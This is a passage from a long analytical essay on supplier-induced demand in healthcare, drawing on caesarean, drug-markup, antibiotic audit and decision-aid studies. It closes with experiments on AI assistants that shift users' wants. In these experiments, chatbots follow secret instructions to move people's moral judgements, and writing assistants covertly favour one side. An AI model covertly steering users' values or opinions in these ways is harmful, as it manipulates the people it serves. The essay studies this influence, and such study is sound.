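Medicaid, the public programme for Americans on low incomes, produced the opposite pattern. *Physician Fees and Procedure Intensity* (Gruber, Kim and Mayzlin, 1998) studied how much more Medicaid paid for a caesarean than for a normal delivery between 1988 and 1992. Where the gap was larger, mothers on Medicaid had more caesareans. The paper calculated that Medicaid's gap being smaller than private insurers' explained between half and three-quarters of the difference in caesarean rates between the two groups of patients.

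NBER's *Lower Medicaid Fees Lead to Fewer Cesarean Births* (1999) gives the researchers' explanation. Medicaid patients make up a small part of most doctors' practices, so a change in Medicaid's fees hardly affects a doctor's income. The substitution effect therefore outweighs the income effect.

This fits the results for heart surgeons and cancer doctors, who had much more income at stake. But the explanation can fit either result, because a researcher can credit the income effect if treatment rises after a fee cut and the substitution effect if it falls. To make a testable prediction, the researcher has to work out beforehand how much of the doctors' income is at stake. Even then, a fall in caesareans after a fee cut is weak evidence about inducement, because it could also happen with fully informed patients.

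Grant (2009), in *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Delivery*, repeated the Medicaid analysis with the same data and methods and found two problems. The original study had accidentally left out some births, and it had not accounted for fees and caesareans following similar trends for other reasons. After correcting for both, Grant estimated that an extra $1,000 for a caesarean raises the rate by about one percentage point, a quarter of the original estimate.

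### China's ban on drug markups

China removed public hospitals' profit on drugs altogether, whereas a fee cut leaves some profit in the service. The hospitals used to sell drugs to patients at up to 15% above cost. They needed the money because the government gave them little funding and set very low prices for doctors' time, about one or two dollars for a consultation. Doctors, whose bonuses depended on hospital revenue, prescribed a great many drugs. In 2009, the government began to require hospitals to sell drugs at cost.

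The ban reached small township health centres several years before the larger county hospitals. Fang, Lei and colleagues (2021) used this delay in *Physician-Induced Demand: Evidence from China's Drug Price Zero-Markup Policy*. They measured how spending changed in the township centres and subtracted the change in the county hospitals over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any trend common to both groups.

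Drug spending per admission fell by 47%, and spending on everything else rose by 32%. The two changes almost cancelled out because drugs were the smaller part of the bill. For example, if a stay had cost 1,000 yuan, with 400 for drugs and 600 for other services, the drugs would then cost 212 and the other services 792, for a total of 1,004.

Spending rose most where doctors had the most discretion. It went up by about 35% for tests, bed fees and nursing, but by only about 7% for medical materials. Patients were about as likely as before to return to hospital after treatment, so the switch had little visible effect on their health.

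Patient demand does not easily explain the change, since cheaper drugs should have led patients to want more of them. Ending a 15% markup lowers the price by about 13%, which can't account for a 47% fall in spending unless doctors also prescribed less or chose cheaper drugs. The same reform had provinces buy drugs centrally, which may have lowered prices further, but cheaper drugs would not explain why patients were given more tests.

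Fang and colleagues argue that drug use would fall and other services rise only if doctors had induced at least part of the demand. The only alternative they consider is that patients decide everything, which leaves out take-it-or-leave-it offers, where patients can only accept or refuse what the hospital proposes. The Chinese results rule out patients' own decisions as the main cause of the shift, but they don't fully distinguish doctors persuading patients from hospitals giving them little choice.

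The distinction may not matter much to anyone trying to control providers. The ban removed one incentive, and the hospitals made up the money through other services. Fang and colleagues cite similar results from a rule that capped drugs at 45% of revenue at China's largest hospitals. Doctors reduced spending on drugs but increased other spending, and the total barely changed. Ding, Liao and Qi (2025) studied the markup ban among outpatients at urban public hospitals in *Will Canceling Drug Price Markup Reduce Medical Expenses*. Spending shifted towards traditional Chinese patent medicines and towards diagnosis and treatment, and total costs rose. Similarly, an AI developer that could no longer sell placement in its assistant's answers might push users harder to buy upgrades.

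### Doctors who believe in the treatment

Doctors also treat similar patients differently for reasons unrelated to changes in pay. A surgeon may operate often because of their training or because they have seen operations go well. Such differences between doctors are the main alternative to induced demand as an explanation for why some places use so much more care than others.

Badinski, Finkelstein and colleagues (2023), in *Geographic Variation in Healthcare Utilization*, studied these differences by following Medicare patients and doctors who moved. Suppose a patient moves from an area where people receive little care to one where they receive a lot. If the patient's own care stays low, the areas probably differ because of their patients. If it jumps, something about the new area is the cause. Doctors who move help identify that cause. A doctor who keeps treating patients intensively after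 moving to a low-use area has brought the habit from the old area, while one who quickly adapts was probably responding to local hospitals or equipment.

Badinski and colleagues found that doctors' average intensity of treatment explains at least a third of the differences between areas. About three-fifths of this comes from different styles within the same specialty, and the rest from the mix of specialties. If two areas differed by $3,000 a year per patient, doctors would account for at least $1,000, including about $600 for style. But a doctor who moves could bring along either a sincere belief or a strong interest in money, so we can't tell from this study of movers which one explains a doctor's style.

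The reason is easier to see in a model from Currie, MacLeod and Musen (2025), in *Doctor Decision Making and Patient Outcomes*. A surgeon examines a patient who may or may not need an operation. The examination gives a noisy score, which averages 1 for patients who need the operation and −1 for those who don't. The surgeon operates if the score is above

cut-off = [ln(L / H) + ln((1 − p) / p)] / (2γ²).

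Here H is what the surgeon gains by operating on a patient who needs the operation, and L is what the surgeon gains by not operating on one who doesn't. Both include the satisfaction of treating the patient correctly, but payment for operating raises H and lowers L. The surgeon believes that a share p of patients need the operation, and γ measures the surgeon's skill at diagnosis.

Two hypothetical surgeons both have γ = 1 and value correct treatment at 1. The first believes that half of all patients need the operation and earns a bonus worth one-third per operation. That makes H four-thirds and L two-thirds, so the cut-off is about −0.35. The second earns no bonus but believes that two-thirds of patients need the operation, which gives the same cut-off. Both will operate on about 26% of the patients who don't need it. Without the bonus, the first surgeon would operate on 16% of them.

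No comparison of the two surgeons' bills or results could distinguish them. But abolishing the bonus would raise the first surgeon's cut-off to 0 and leave the second surgeon's unchanged. A dated change in pay is therefore better evidence than a difference between regions. Cancer doctors, for example, are unlikely to have changed their minds about chemotherapy in the same month that Medicare changed its payments.

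Money could still change beliefs slowly. An obstetrician who began doing more caesareans for the income might come to see them as good practice, and would then continue after the income recovered. Gruber and Owings tested for something like this and found that caesarean rates responded just as strongly when a state's fertility was rising as when it was falling. This suggests that obstetricians had not come to see the extra caesareans they did for income as good practice, at least within a decade.

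A doctor's sincere belief in a treatment can be as bad for patients as inducement. Currie and colleagues mention bloodletting, which doctors practised for centuries, perhaps encouraged by the patients who happened to survive. They also describe a study of "cowboys", doctors who recommend more aggressive treatment than clinical guidelines support. Areas with more cowboys spent considerably more on heart attack patients, but those patients were no more likely to survive. An AI developer whose staff sincerely think that people should delegate their writing would resemble the second surgeon, and removing the developer's financial interest would not change its advice.

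### Recent results from France and Australia

Two studies from 2025 fit the earlier findings less neatly. In 2017, France raised the standard fee for a visit to a general practitioner from €23 to €25, about 9%. *Physician Labor Supply, Financial Incentives, and Access to Healthcare* (Wilner and Choné, 2025) found that doctors' activity also grew by nearly 9%. Visits are presumably a large part of a general practitioner's income, so by the reasoning that worked for heart surgeons, the income effect should have been strong and activity should have fallen.

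The French doctors mostly saw more people. The number of services per patient hardly changed, and prescriptions per patient fell. Doctors early in their careers responded strongly, while older doctors barely responded. This looks more like doctors opening extra appointments than talking patients into extra care. Total activity would have looked the same in both cases, so it is useful to count clients separately from services per client.

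Australian specialists often work in both public and private hospitals, and private insurance pays for much of their private work. The share of people with this insurance fell from 47.4% in 2015 to about 44% in 2020, mainly because it had become expensive and covered less. *The responses of physicians to a fall in demand for voluntary private health insurance* (Scott, Méndez and Yong, 2025) followed 588 specialists. Those who had depended most on private hospitals lost more work there, which gave them a reason to bring patients back for extra consultations outside hospital.

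They do not seem to have done so, since Scott and colleagues found no compensating rise in these consultations. They did find weak evidence that the specialists worked longer hours in public hospitals and lowered some of their fees, as sellers in an ordinary market might. There was also weak evidence that the specialists billed for more expensive types of consultation, which the researchers interpret as upcoding. Upcoding, or charging the insurer or the patient for a more complex service than the patient received, does not change what the patient wants.

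Finding no response does not rule out inducement, and the sample is another reason for caution. Only 2,216 of the roughly 12,000 doctors asked agreed to have their survey answers linked to their billing records, and doctors who bill aggressively had the least reason to agree.

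## Comparisons of informed and uninformed patients

Studies of doctors' pay show that money affects treatment, but most don't show whether patients' ignorance plays a part. Researchers can test this more directly by comparing patients who know different amounts about medicine. If a surgeon sells needless operations by taking advantage of what patients don't know, the tactic should fail when the patient is another surgeon.

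The first comparisons did not find what the theory predicts. Johnson describes a 1974 study in which Bunker and Brown compared doctors' families with the families of other professionals, such as lawyers and ministers, in the same county. The doctors' families reported at least as much surgery as the others. In 1982, Hay and Leahy also found that doctors used more care, even after adjusting for income, insurance and health. But a 1993 Swiss survey found that ordinary people were a third more likely than doctors and their relatives to have had one of seven major operations.

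Doctors differ from ministers in more than medical knowledge. They may find it easier to get an appointment or have more faith in surgery, and either could hide the effect of knowledge. One solution is to compare the two groups twice, once where the provider gains from doing more and once where it loses. If knowledge explains the difference between the groups, that difference should reverse.

### Doctors who gave birth

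Johnson and Rehavi ran this test on childbirth, where a mother in labour can't go elsewhere for a second opinion. They matched California's birth records from 1996 to 2005 with the state's register of doctors. They limited the sample to first births in families where at least one parent had a degree, which left about 580,000 births, including 3,286 to doctors. In Texas, they identified doctors by the occupations that parents gave on birth records.

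In most hospitals, a caesarean typically paid more than a normal birth. In these Californian hospitals, mothers who were doctors had a caesarean rate 2.1 percentage points (7%) lower than that of similar mothers who were not, about 29% of whom had the operation. In Texas, the rate for doctors was 2.8 points (8.5%) lower.

The whole difference in California came from caesareans that followed an attempt at a normal birth. Caesareans planned in advance were equally common in both groups. So the difference arose among mothers who had tried to avoid surgery, and it arose in the delivery room, where medical guidelines on when to stop labour are often vague.

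Some doctors know more about childbirth than others. In Texas, mothers who were doctors in a relevant field, such as obstetrics, surgery or paediatrics, had a caesarean rate about 4 percentage points below that of mothers who weren't doctors. For doctors in other specialties, the gap was only about 1 point. Professional courtesy alone wouldn't explain this difference, because it should have benefited doctors in all specialties equally.

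About 15% of Californian births took place in hospitals run by a health maintenance organisation (HMO), a type of insurer. Nearly all its doctors earned salaries, and medical groups could earn extra by staying under budget, so caesareans cost the groups money. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each group of mothers' caesarean rate and the rate among mothers who were not doctors and gave birth in other hospitals, after adjusting for health and background.

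| | Other hospitals, which gained from caesareans | HMO hospitals, which lost |
|---|---|---|
| Mothers who were not doctors | 0 (the baseline) | −4.9 |
| Mothers who were doctors | −2.0 | −1.5 |

The caesarean rate for mothers who were not doctors was nearly 5 percentage points higher in hospitals that gained from surgery than in HMO hospitals, while the rate for doctors was almost the same in both. In the HMO hospitals, doctors had caesareans at a higher rate than other mothers, as the model predicts when a provider earns more by providing less treatment.

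The reversal of the gap between doctors and other mothers is harder to explain away than either comparison alone. A dislike of surgery might explain why doctors had a lower caesarean rate in most hospitals, and healthier mothers might explain why HMO hospitals had a lower rate overall, but neither explains the reversal. Doctors' preferences could explain it only if doctors who disliked caesareans chose one kind of hospital and doctors who liked them chose the other.

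The reversal is less certain than the overall difference, because only 520 doctors gave birth in the HMO hospitals. The gap changed by an estimated 5.5 points, but anything from 1 to 10 would fit the data. Most of the extra caesareans that doctors had in HMO hospitals were planned. Guidelines for planned caesareans are clearer and mothers have weeks to get a second opinion, so Johnson and Rehavi's account of why ignorance matters in the delivery room doesn't explain that part of the result.

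### Other explanations for the caesarean gap

In California, mothers who were doctors had 9% fewer unplanned caesareans than other mothers at the same hospital, so knowing which hospitals to avoid doesn't fully explain their lower rate. They might also know which obstetricians to avoid. In Texas, where some records named the obstetrician, mothers who were doctors had 6.5% fewer caesareans than other patients of the same obstetrician, although this estimate is imprecise.

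Doctors might also want to return to work quickly, which is easier after a vaginal birth. Self-employed women have a similar reason, but they had about as many caesareans as other educated women. Doctors also did not avoid medical intervention in general, since they were more likely to have drugs to start labour and, in Texas, epidurals for pain.

Fear of lawsuits might also explain the gap, since an obstetrician who trusts a colleague not to sue might let a difficult labour go on for longer. But it is hard to see why that trust would depend on the colleague's specialty, and the gap was if anything larger in Texas, where the law is friendlier to obstetricians. Letting risky labours continue should also have led to more complications. Outside the HMO hospitals, 4.5% of mothers overall had infections, and the rate for mothers who were doctors was about 1.2 percentage points lower than for similar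 mothers who weren't. The doctors also had fewer serious tears, even though tears result from vaginal births.

Johnson and Rehavi could not rule out that obstetricians take more care when treating other doctors. Mothers who were doctors had slightly lower hospital bills than other mothers, so any extra care must have been attention that nobody charged for.

At Medicare's rates, an obstetrician earned $369 more for a caesarean than for a normal birth, so a difference of 2 percentage points in the caesarean rate was worth only about $7 per birth. The time that a caesarean saves may have mattered more than the money.

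The study also doesn't show how people's ultimate goals change, because a mother who agrees to stop labour still wants a safe birth.

### Doctors as patients in the US military

In *Is Great Information Good Enough?* (2019), Frakes, Gruber and Jena asked how much care would improve if every patient knew as much as a doctor. The US military insures its members and their families, and its records show which patients are military doctors. The researchers compared these doctors with other officers, whose pay and working hours were similar, and compared the two groups' families. The study covered care that patients often get needlessly and care that nearly every eligible patient should get.

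| Type of care | Average rate | Difference for doctors, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Caesareans, leaving out twins, breech births and mothers with an earlier caesarean | 18.4% | −2.9 |
| Needless chest X-ray before low-risk surgery | 9.6% | −2.2 |
| Any needless test before low-risk surgery | 35.1% | −0.5 (could be chance) |
| All recommended checks for diabetes | 57.8% | +0.6 (could be chance) |
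| Statins for at least 80% of the year, for heart disease | 46.7% | −1.7 (could be chance) |
| Share of days with a supply of blood pressure medicine in the first year | 72.3% | +1.9 |

Fewer than half of the doctors with heart disease took statins as regularly as guidelines recommend. Doctors' children were slightly more likely than other officers' children to get several recommended vaccines. Frakes and colleagues concluded that doctors did not always follow guidelines better than other patients, and that when they did, the difference was small.

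The researchers also tested whether the doctors' advantage came from resisting inducement. Doctors on military bases earn salaries, while private doctors off base mostly earn a fee for each service, so resisting inducement should have made more difference off base. It didn't, and for the officers' own caesareans, the gap may even have been larger on base.

### How far the two studies disagree

Where Frakes and colleagues found a clear effect on caesareans, it was between 6% and 15%, close to Johnson and Rehavi's result. Frakes and colleagues call the effect modest because they compare it with the World Health Organization's view that caesareans should make up only 10–15% of births. Among the officers, the rate for all births was 31%, and the rate for doctors was about 1.7 points lower, which closes only about a tenth of the gap between 31% and 15%. Patients' knowledge could protect them from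 some inducement even if most overuse has other causes, such as hospital routines that apply to everyone.

The two studies also cover different kinds of care. Doctors do not profit when a patient forgets to take statins, so an informed patient has no sales pitch to resist. The small differences in the statin study suggest that knowledge doesn't prevent ordinary neglect, but they are not evidence against inducement. Tests before surgery are a better comparison because a provider may earn money from them. But most patients in the study paid nothing for these tests, and a doctor who is the patient may not bother to argue about a blood test they think is pointless.

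The disagreement about payment is more serious. Johnson and Rehavi compared hospitals that made money from caesareans with hospitals that lost money on them. A salaried military doctor neither gains nor loses, so we would expect the gap between informed and uninformed patients to disappear on the base but not to reverse, and that smaller change is harder to detect. Among the officers, the margin of error for the overall caesarean gap was already about 2.5 points either way, so a difference of 2 points between settings could easily have gone unnoticed. The sample of families was much larger, but a doctor's spouse may not know what the doctor knows. The military results therefore neither confirm nor rule out that money explains the gap.

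Frakes and colleagues suggest that even well-informed patients may defer to whoever is treating them. If so, comparing informed and uninformed patients can miss inducement entirely, because both groups accept the same bad advice. Expert users of an AI assistant could defer in the same way. An accountant's expertise doesn't help if she accepts the assistant's suggestion of bookkeeping software without thinking.

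### Actors with colds in China

Groups of real patients who differ in knowledge always differ in other ways too. Audit studies can reduce these other differences by using trained actors, who pose as clients and vary one thing they say.

In *Patient knowledge and antibiotic abuse*, Currie, Lin and Zhang (2011) sent pairs of actors to the same Chinese doctors to report identical flu-like symptoms. One actor in each pair also mentioned having read online that people with a simple cold or flu should not take antibiotics. Doctors prescribed antibiotics less often to the actors who said this, and these actors' drugs cost less.

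Unfortunately, a doctor who hears the remark learns that the patient is informed, but may also infer that the patient would rather not have antibiotics. A perfectly loyal doctor who had assumed that most patients want them might then prescribe fewer.

Currie, Lin and Meng (2012), in *Using Audit Studies to Test for Physician Induced Demand*, acknowledged this problem and designed a larger experiment to deal with it. Fifteen students made 300 visits to 60 Beijing hospitals, complaining of tiredness, a sore throat and a temperature of 37°C. Under official guidelines, these symptoms did not justify antibiotics. The ban on drug markups had not yet reached these hospitals, so they still profited from prescriptions. Some students made the remark about antibiotics. Others asked for a prescription to take to a relative's drugstore, so that the hospital would earn nothing from it. A third group did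 both.

| Share of visits in which the doctor prescribed antibiotics | Hospital could sell the drugs | Patient would buy them elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Patient made no remark about antibiotics | 63.3% | 11.7% |
| Patient made the remark | 43.3% | 8.3% |

The most informative result is the fall from 63.3% to 11.7%. Doctors who believed that antibiotics would help, or that the patient wanted them, could have prescribed them for the patient to buy elsewhere. Most did not, which suggests that they knew the drugs were unnecessary. McGuire's definition of induced demand depends partly on what doctors think is best for the patient, and studies of fees and incomes rarely provide such good evidence of this.

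Another group of students gave the doctor a cheap pen at the start of the visit. These doctors gave more helpful advice and prescribed antibiotics in 50% of visits, a reduction that was statistically significant after adjusting for differences between the students. If doctors had thought patients wanted antibiotics, we would expect a friendly gesture to make them prescribe more.

The drugstore request has other possible interpretations. The students said the relative would give them a discount, so they may have seemed short of money. Doctors were also less likely to give them helpful advice or say goodbye politely, and perhaps lost interest in them altogether.

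This experiment provides strong evidence that money influenced doctors, but not that it mattered more when patients seemed uninformed. The remark lowered the prescription rate by 20 percentage points when the hospital could sell the drugs and by only 3 when it couldn't, which resembles Johnson and Rehavi's result. But the researchers could not distinguish the difference between these reductions from chance. When the hospital couldn't sell the drugs, the rate without the remark was only 11.7%, so it could not have fallen by 20 points. In proportion, the remark reduced prescriptions by about 30% in both cases.

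The journal version, *Addressing antibiotic abuse in China* (2014), limits its conclusion to young and healthy patients like the students. *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* reports an even larger effect from the published work, in which antibiotic prescriptions fell from 85% to 14% of visits when the hospital had nothing to gain.

Audit studies use actors who follow a script, so they can show what a provider tries to sell but not whether the attempt changes what real clients want. *Weighing patient attributes in antibiotic prescribing for upper respiratory tract infections* argues that, after several rounds of reform in China, pressure from patients has replaced doctors' incentives as the main cause of overprescribing. If years of needless prescriptions led patients to expect antibiotics, doctors are now responding to a demand their profession helped create.

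### Requests for an advertised antidepressant

American drug companies may advertise prescription drugs to the public, but patients need a doctor's approval to get them. In *Influence of patients' requests for direct-to-consumer advertised antidepressants*, Kravitz, Epstein and colleagues (2005) studied how doctors respond when patients ask for such drugs. They sent actors to doctors to report symptoms of either major depression or adjustment disorder, a temporary low mood brought on by circumstances. Some actors asked for Paxil, a heavily advertised antidepressant, some asked about medication without naming a brand, and the rest made no request.

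About 55% of the actors who portrayed adjustment disorder and asked for Paxil received an antidepressant, according to the consumer publication Worst Pills, Best Pills. Two-thirds of these prescriptions were for Paxil. Of the actors who described the same symptoms but made no request, 10% received an antidepressant, and none received Paxil.

The actors were randomly assigned to ask for Paxil or not, so doctors' opinions of the drug or links with its manufacturer can't explain the difference. A manufacturer can therefore influence an adviser through the client, without offering the adviser anything. The same could happen if the bicycle company's owner read a vendor's article about closure rates and then asked an independent assistant for the tool with the highest closure rate. The assistant would be passing on the vendor's criterion even though its developer had nothing to gain from the answer.

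Patients' requests also affected diagnoses. The US National Institute of Mental Health's summary *Actor patients requests for medications boost prescribing for depression* reports that doctors considered and recorded a mental health diagnosis for 50% of the actors portraying adjustment disorder who asked for medication, compared with 18% of those who didn't. The recorded diagnoses are therefore a poor check on whether patients needed the treatment, as with the extra caesareans of the 1970s.

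For actors with major depression, the corresponding figures were 88% and 65%, and here a request probably helped. California Healthline's *Prescriptions More Likely When Patients Mention Specific Drugs From Advertisements, Study Finds* reports that the researchers concluded advertising might prevent undertreatment as well as promote overtreatment. Kravitz thought that the best care followed requests that didn't name a drug. deGier (2006), in *Patients' requests for antidepressants can influence physician evaluation of depression*, describes a related study in which doctors evaluated patients more thoroughly, and were more likely to ask about suicide, after a general request than after a request for a brand or no request. Perhaps doctors investigate more after a general request than a brand request because they can't answer it by just approving or refusing a drug.

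The actors had scripts, so the experiment doesn't show how often advertisements lead real patients to make such requests. *Critical Test of the Beneficial Consequences of Lifting the Ban* summarises a study in which Mintzes and colleagues compared an American setting, where this advertising was legal, with a Canadian one, where it wasn't. More advertising was associated with more requests and more prescriptions. The two places could have differed in other ways, but together with the experiment, the comparison makes it plausible that advertisers influence what doctors prescribe.

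### Trials of decision aids

If patients' ignorance makes inducement possible, informing them might prevent it. A patient decision aid, such as a leaflet or video, sets out the options for a medical decision and the evidence on their benefits and harms. It also helps patients work out which features matter to them. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, covered 209 trials of these aids in *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024).

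The trials of decision aids had 107,698 participants and covered 71 decisions, including cancer screening and joint replacement. Jenkins reports in *Benefits of using decision aids highlighted in updated Cochrane review* that the aids gave people better knowledge and a more accurate idea of the risks than usual care did. People's choices also matched their values more clearly, and consultations took little extra time.

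A leaflet won't teach a patient as much as a medical degree, and the military study found that even doctors' knowledge made only a modest difference. But a decision aid may have an advantage over general knowledge because it reaches patients when they face a particular decision and makes clear that they have a choice. That might reduce the deference that Frakes and colleagues suspect.

The better match between values and choices is harder to interpret. The aid helps patients clarify their values, so the match could improve because they made a better choice or because their stated values moved towards the choice they were going to make anyway. The bicycle company's product matched its owner's list for the second reason. Researchers could distinguish the two by recording patients' values before they see the aid, although some patients may not have formed clear views by then.

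Whoever writes a decision aid also advises the patients who use it. In a truthful leaflet, a company that makes artificial knees could ask patients how much they value pain relief without asking how they feel about months of recovery. The assistant made a similar omission when it left technical advice off the bicycle company's list.

Better knowledge also doesn't directly show less inducement. To test for inducement, researchers could give an aid to a random half of patients at clinics that profit from an operation and at clinics where surgeons earn a salary. If the aid works by helping patients resist a sales pitch, it should reduce operations more at the clinics that profit. If it reduces them equally at both, patients may instead have learned that they don't want surgery.

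## Randomised experiments on whether assistants change what people want

Researchers who study AI assistants can randomly assign who talks to an assistant and what instructions it follows, whereas economists who study doctors often have to wait for a fee cut or a fall in births. Randomised experiments have covered people's demand for AI, the values they apply to a decision, and their opinions on public issues.

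### Demand for AI itself

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall an emotional experience from the past month and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. About two-thirds chose the AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, regardless of their choice. People knew which they were talking to, and the AI and the human listeners had the same instructions to be supportive. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in another, and the combined results cover 944 people.

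Afterwards, 70.1% of the people who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Among people who had originally asked for a person, those who got an AI instead were also more likely to choose an AI next time than those who got a person.

Most of this gap of about 25 points seems to come from people warming to humans rather than to AI. The group sizes that Shi and colleagues report imply that 67.7% of the people who talked to an AI had originally asked for one, so the share choosing AI rose by only about 2 points in that group. Among those who talked to a person, it fell from 62.2% to 45.5%. The comparison is rough, partly because the later question offered "a human stranger" instead of another participant, but it shows how much the result depends on what the other group does. If that group had spent five minutes doing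 a crossword, the effect of talking to an AI might have looked much smaller.

### Learning about quality or wanting something different

A five-minute conversation also lets people try the product. Someone who has never confided in an AI may learn that it listens better than they expected, which nobody would call manipulation. But the conversation could also change what they look for in a listener, and they would make the same choice at the end either way.

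Suppose a person scores listeners out of 7 for emotional support and for not being judgemental, and cares about both equally. They expect an AI to score 4 for support and 6 for not judging, and a stranger to score 6 and 5. The table shows their overall score for each listener.

| | AI | Stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 5 | 5.5 |
| If the person finds that the AI deserves 5.5 for support | 5.75 | 5.5 |
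| If the person comes to care only a third as much about support as about not being judged | 5.5 | 5.25 |

Someone who changes their rating of how supportive the AI is has learned something but kept the same criteria, whereas someone who stops caring much about support has changed their criteria without learning anything about either listener. To tell these apart, a researcher has to measure people's beliefs about the options separately from how much each quality matters to them, both before and after the experiment.

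Shi and colleagues found that after talking to an AI, people rated its emotional support 1.07 points higher on a seven-point scale and found it less judgemental than they had expected. People who had asked for a human ended up rating the AI's support about as highly as those who had asked for an AI had rated it at the start. People who talked to a stranger rated strangers 1.23 points higher for being non-judgemental, which would help to explain why so many of them switched to preferring humans. These results suggest that people were learning. But the researchers asked people how much each quality mattered to them before the conversation and not after it, so their criteria may have changed as well.

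People may also have learned the wrong lesson. Five minutes with a sympathetic chatbot is weak evidence about a year of confiding in one, and the experiments compared the chatbot with a stranger, not a friend or a therapist. The ratings also reflected more than quality. People who had asked for the AI enjoyed talking to it more and felt more empathy from it than people who had asked for a human, even though a language model scored the AI's messages as equally empathetic for both groups. People weren't randomly assigned a preference, so the groups may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that satisfaction partly reflects what people wanted beforehand.

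### A month of daily conversations

Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and could choose both a chatbot and a human.

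| Topic of the conversations | Would choose AI: before → after | Would choose a human: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

Using ChatGPT every day doesn't seem to have been enough, since people who kept to non-personal topics hardly changed. That fits the learning explanation, because someone who never mentions a family quarrel finds out little about how ChatGPT responds to one. Learning is harder to credit for the fall in demand for humans, because participants could choose both ChatGPT and a human, and a month with ChatGPT presumably taught them little about their friends. They may have come to want human company less when they were upset, or they may have stopped ticking their second choice once they had a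 new favourite.

On the first day, preference for AI was already 11 points higher among the people with personal topics, a gap that chance would rarely produce in groups of about 330. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled ended up in the analysis, so perhaps people who disliked confiding in a chatbot dropped out when they had to do it daily. Shi and colleagues adjusted for initial preference for AI and still found a larger shift with personal topics. But this adjustment would not fully correct for dropout if the people who stayed were also the readiest to change.

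The more often ChatGPT validated a participant's feelings, the more likely that person was to choose AI at the end of the study. The study did not randomise validation, so people who were already warming to ChatGPT may have confided more and received more validation. It also measured only what people said they would choose, and did not record whether they called their friends less.

### A thinking partner that recommends nothing

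An assistant could also change how much weight people give to different considerations. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas that other people had posted online. In one, a person had to decide whether to take a better job in another city when their partner preferred to stay. Participants wrote advice on each dilemma, then filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

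For the second dilemma, 150 participants first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which the researchers had instructed to act as a "thinking partner" that helps people reason and never recommends anything. The other 50 read a fixed text that set out considerations already in the post. The researchers had compiled this text from the same three models. Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma.

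The main measure was "personal focus", the average importance people gave to values that serve their own interests, such as achievement and independence, minus the average importance they gave to social values, such as tradition and caring for others. People in all groups began by giving slightly more weight to the social values. Compared with the readers, those who talked to an AI moved towards personal focus by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. All three models had similar effects, although their instructions mentioned no values.

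By the end of the third task, there was no detectable difference between the other participants' scores and the readers'. Roughly a third of the gap closed because the readers' scores kept rising, and the rest because the other participants' scores fell back.

This is a cleaner test of changed wants than the emotional support experiments, because people reported on a questionnaire what mattered to them rather than which product they would choose. The weight they gave to different values changed, at least for a few minutes. It is less clear that the AI's choice of considerations caused the change. The conversations took several minutes longer than the reading, and Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the exchange from that of the extra time and thought. They also did not score which side people's advice favoured, so we don't know whether anyone recommended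 the new job who would otherwise have advised against it. The change came mainly from higher ratings for values such as achievement, and people did not report caring much less about others.

Participants' opinions of the AI did not predict how much their values changed, so a developer that relied on satisfaction ratings would probably have missed the effect.

In partial contrast, *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models that simply informed people about political issues had no detectable effect on their positions, while models instructed to argue for a side clearly did. The results are compatible, because a small change in how much someone values achievement need not change their view on a particular policy.

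### Moral judgements after two weeks

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that was told which way to argue. They recruited 53 young adults in Hong Kong, who rated how immoral eight acts were on a nine-point scale. One act was a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. Participants discussed four of the acts with the chatbot for five minutes each. The chatbot had secret instructions to argue for leniency if the participant had rated the act above 5, and for strictness if they had rated it below 5. For the other four acts, participants made small talk with a different chatbot about subjects such as cats and dogs.

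| Average rating of immorality | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Small talk (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift there anyway when people answer a second time. To check for this, Teng and colleagues looked at ratings of acts that participants had not discussed. These had not drifted straight after the small talk, so drift does not explain the immediate effect. Two weeks later, however, ratings of undiscussed acts that had started above 5 had also fallen, while ratings of the discussed acts stayed about where the chatbot had left them. The researchers treat this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but the gap between discussed and undiscussed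 acts had narrowed, so some of the change at two weeks would probably have happened without the chatbot.

Small talk is also a weak control, because thinking about the teacher for five minutes, alone or with a friend, might make anyone's verdict more moderate.

Participants rated the two chatbots as equally likeable and convincing, so the researchers infer that people did not notice the attempt to influence them. The chatbots did not reliably change how much punishment people thought the acts deserved. Participants may also have changed their verdicts without changing their values. When arguing for leniency, the chatbot had instructions to bring up motives and the pressures of the situation. A participant who now imagines an exhausted teacher with forty pupils may judge the teacher less harshly but have the same view of hitting children as before.

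### Writing assistants with a bias

Several experiments have tested whether people's opinions shift when they write with an AI assistant that covertly favours one side. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes one in which Maurice Jakesch had more than 1,500 people write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those given an assistant that favoured one side were twice as likely as people who wrote without AI to produce a paragraph agreeing with the assistant. They were also significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

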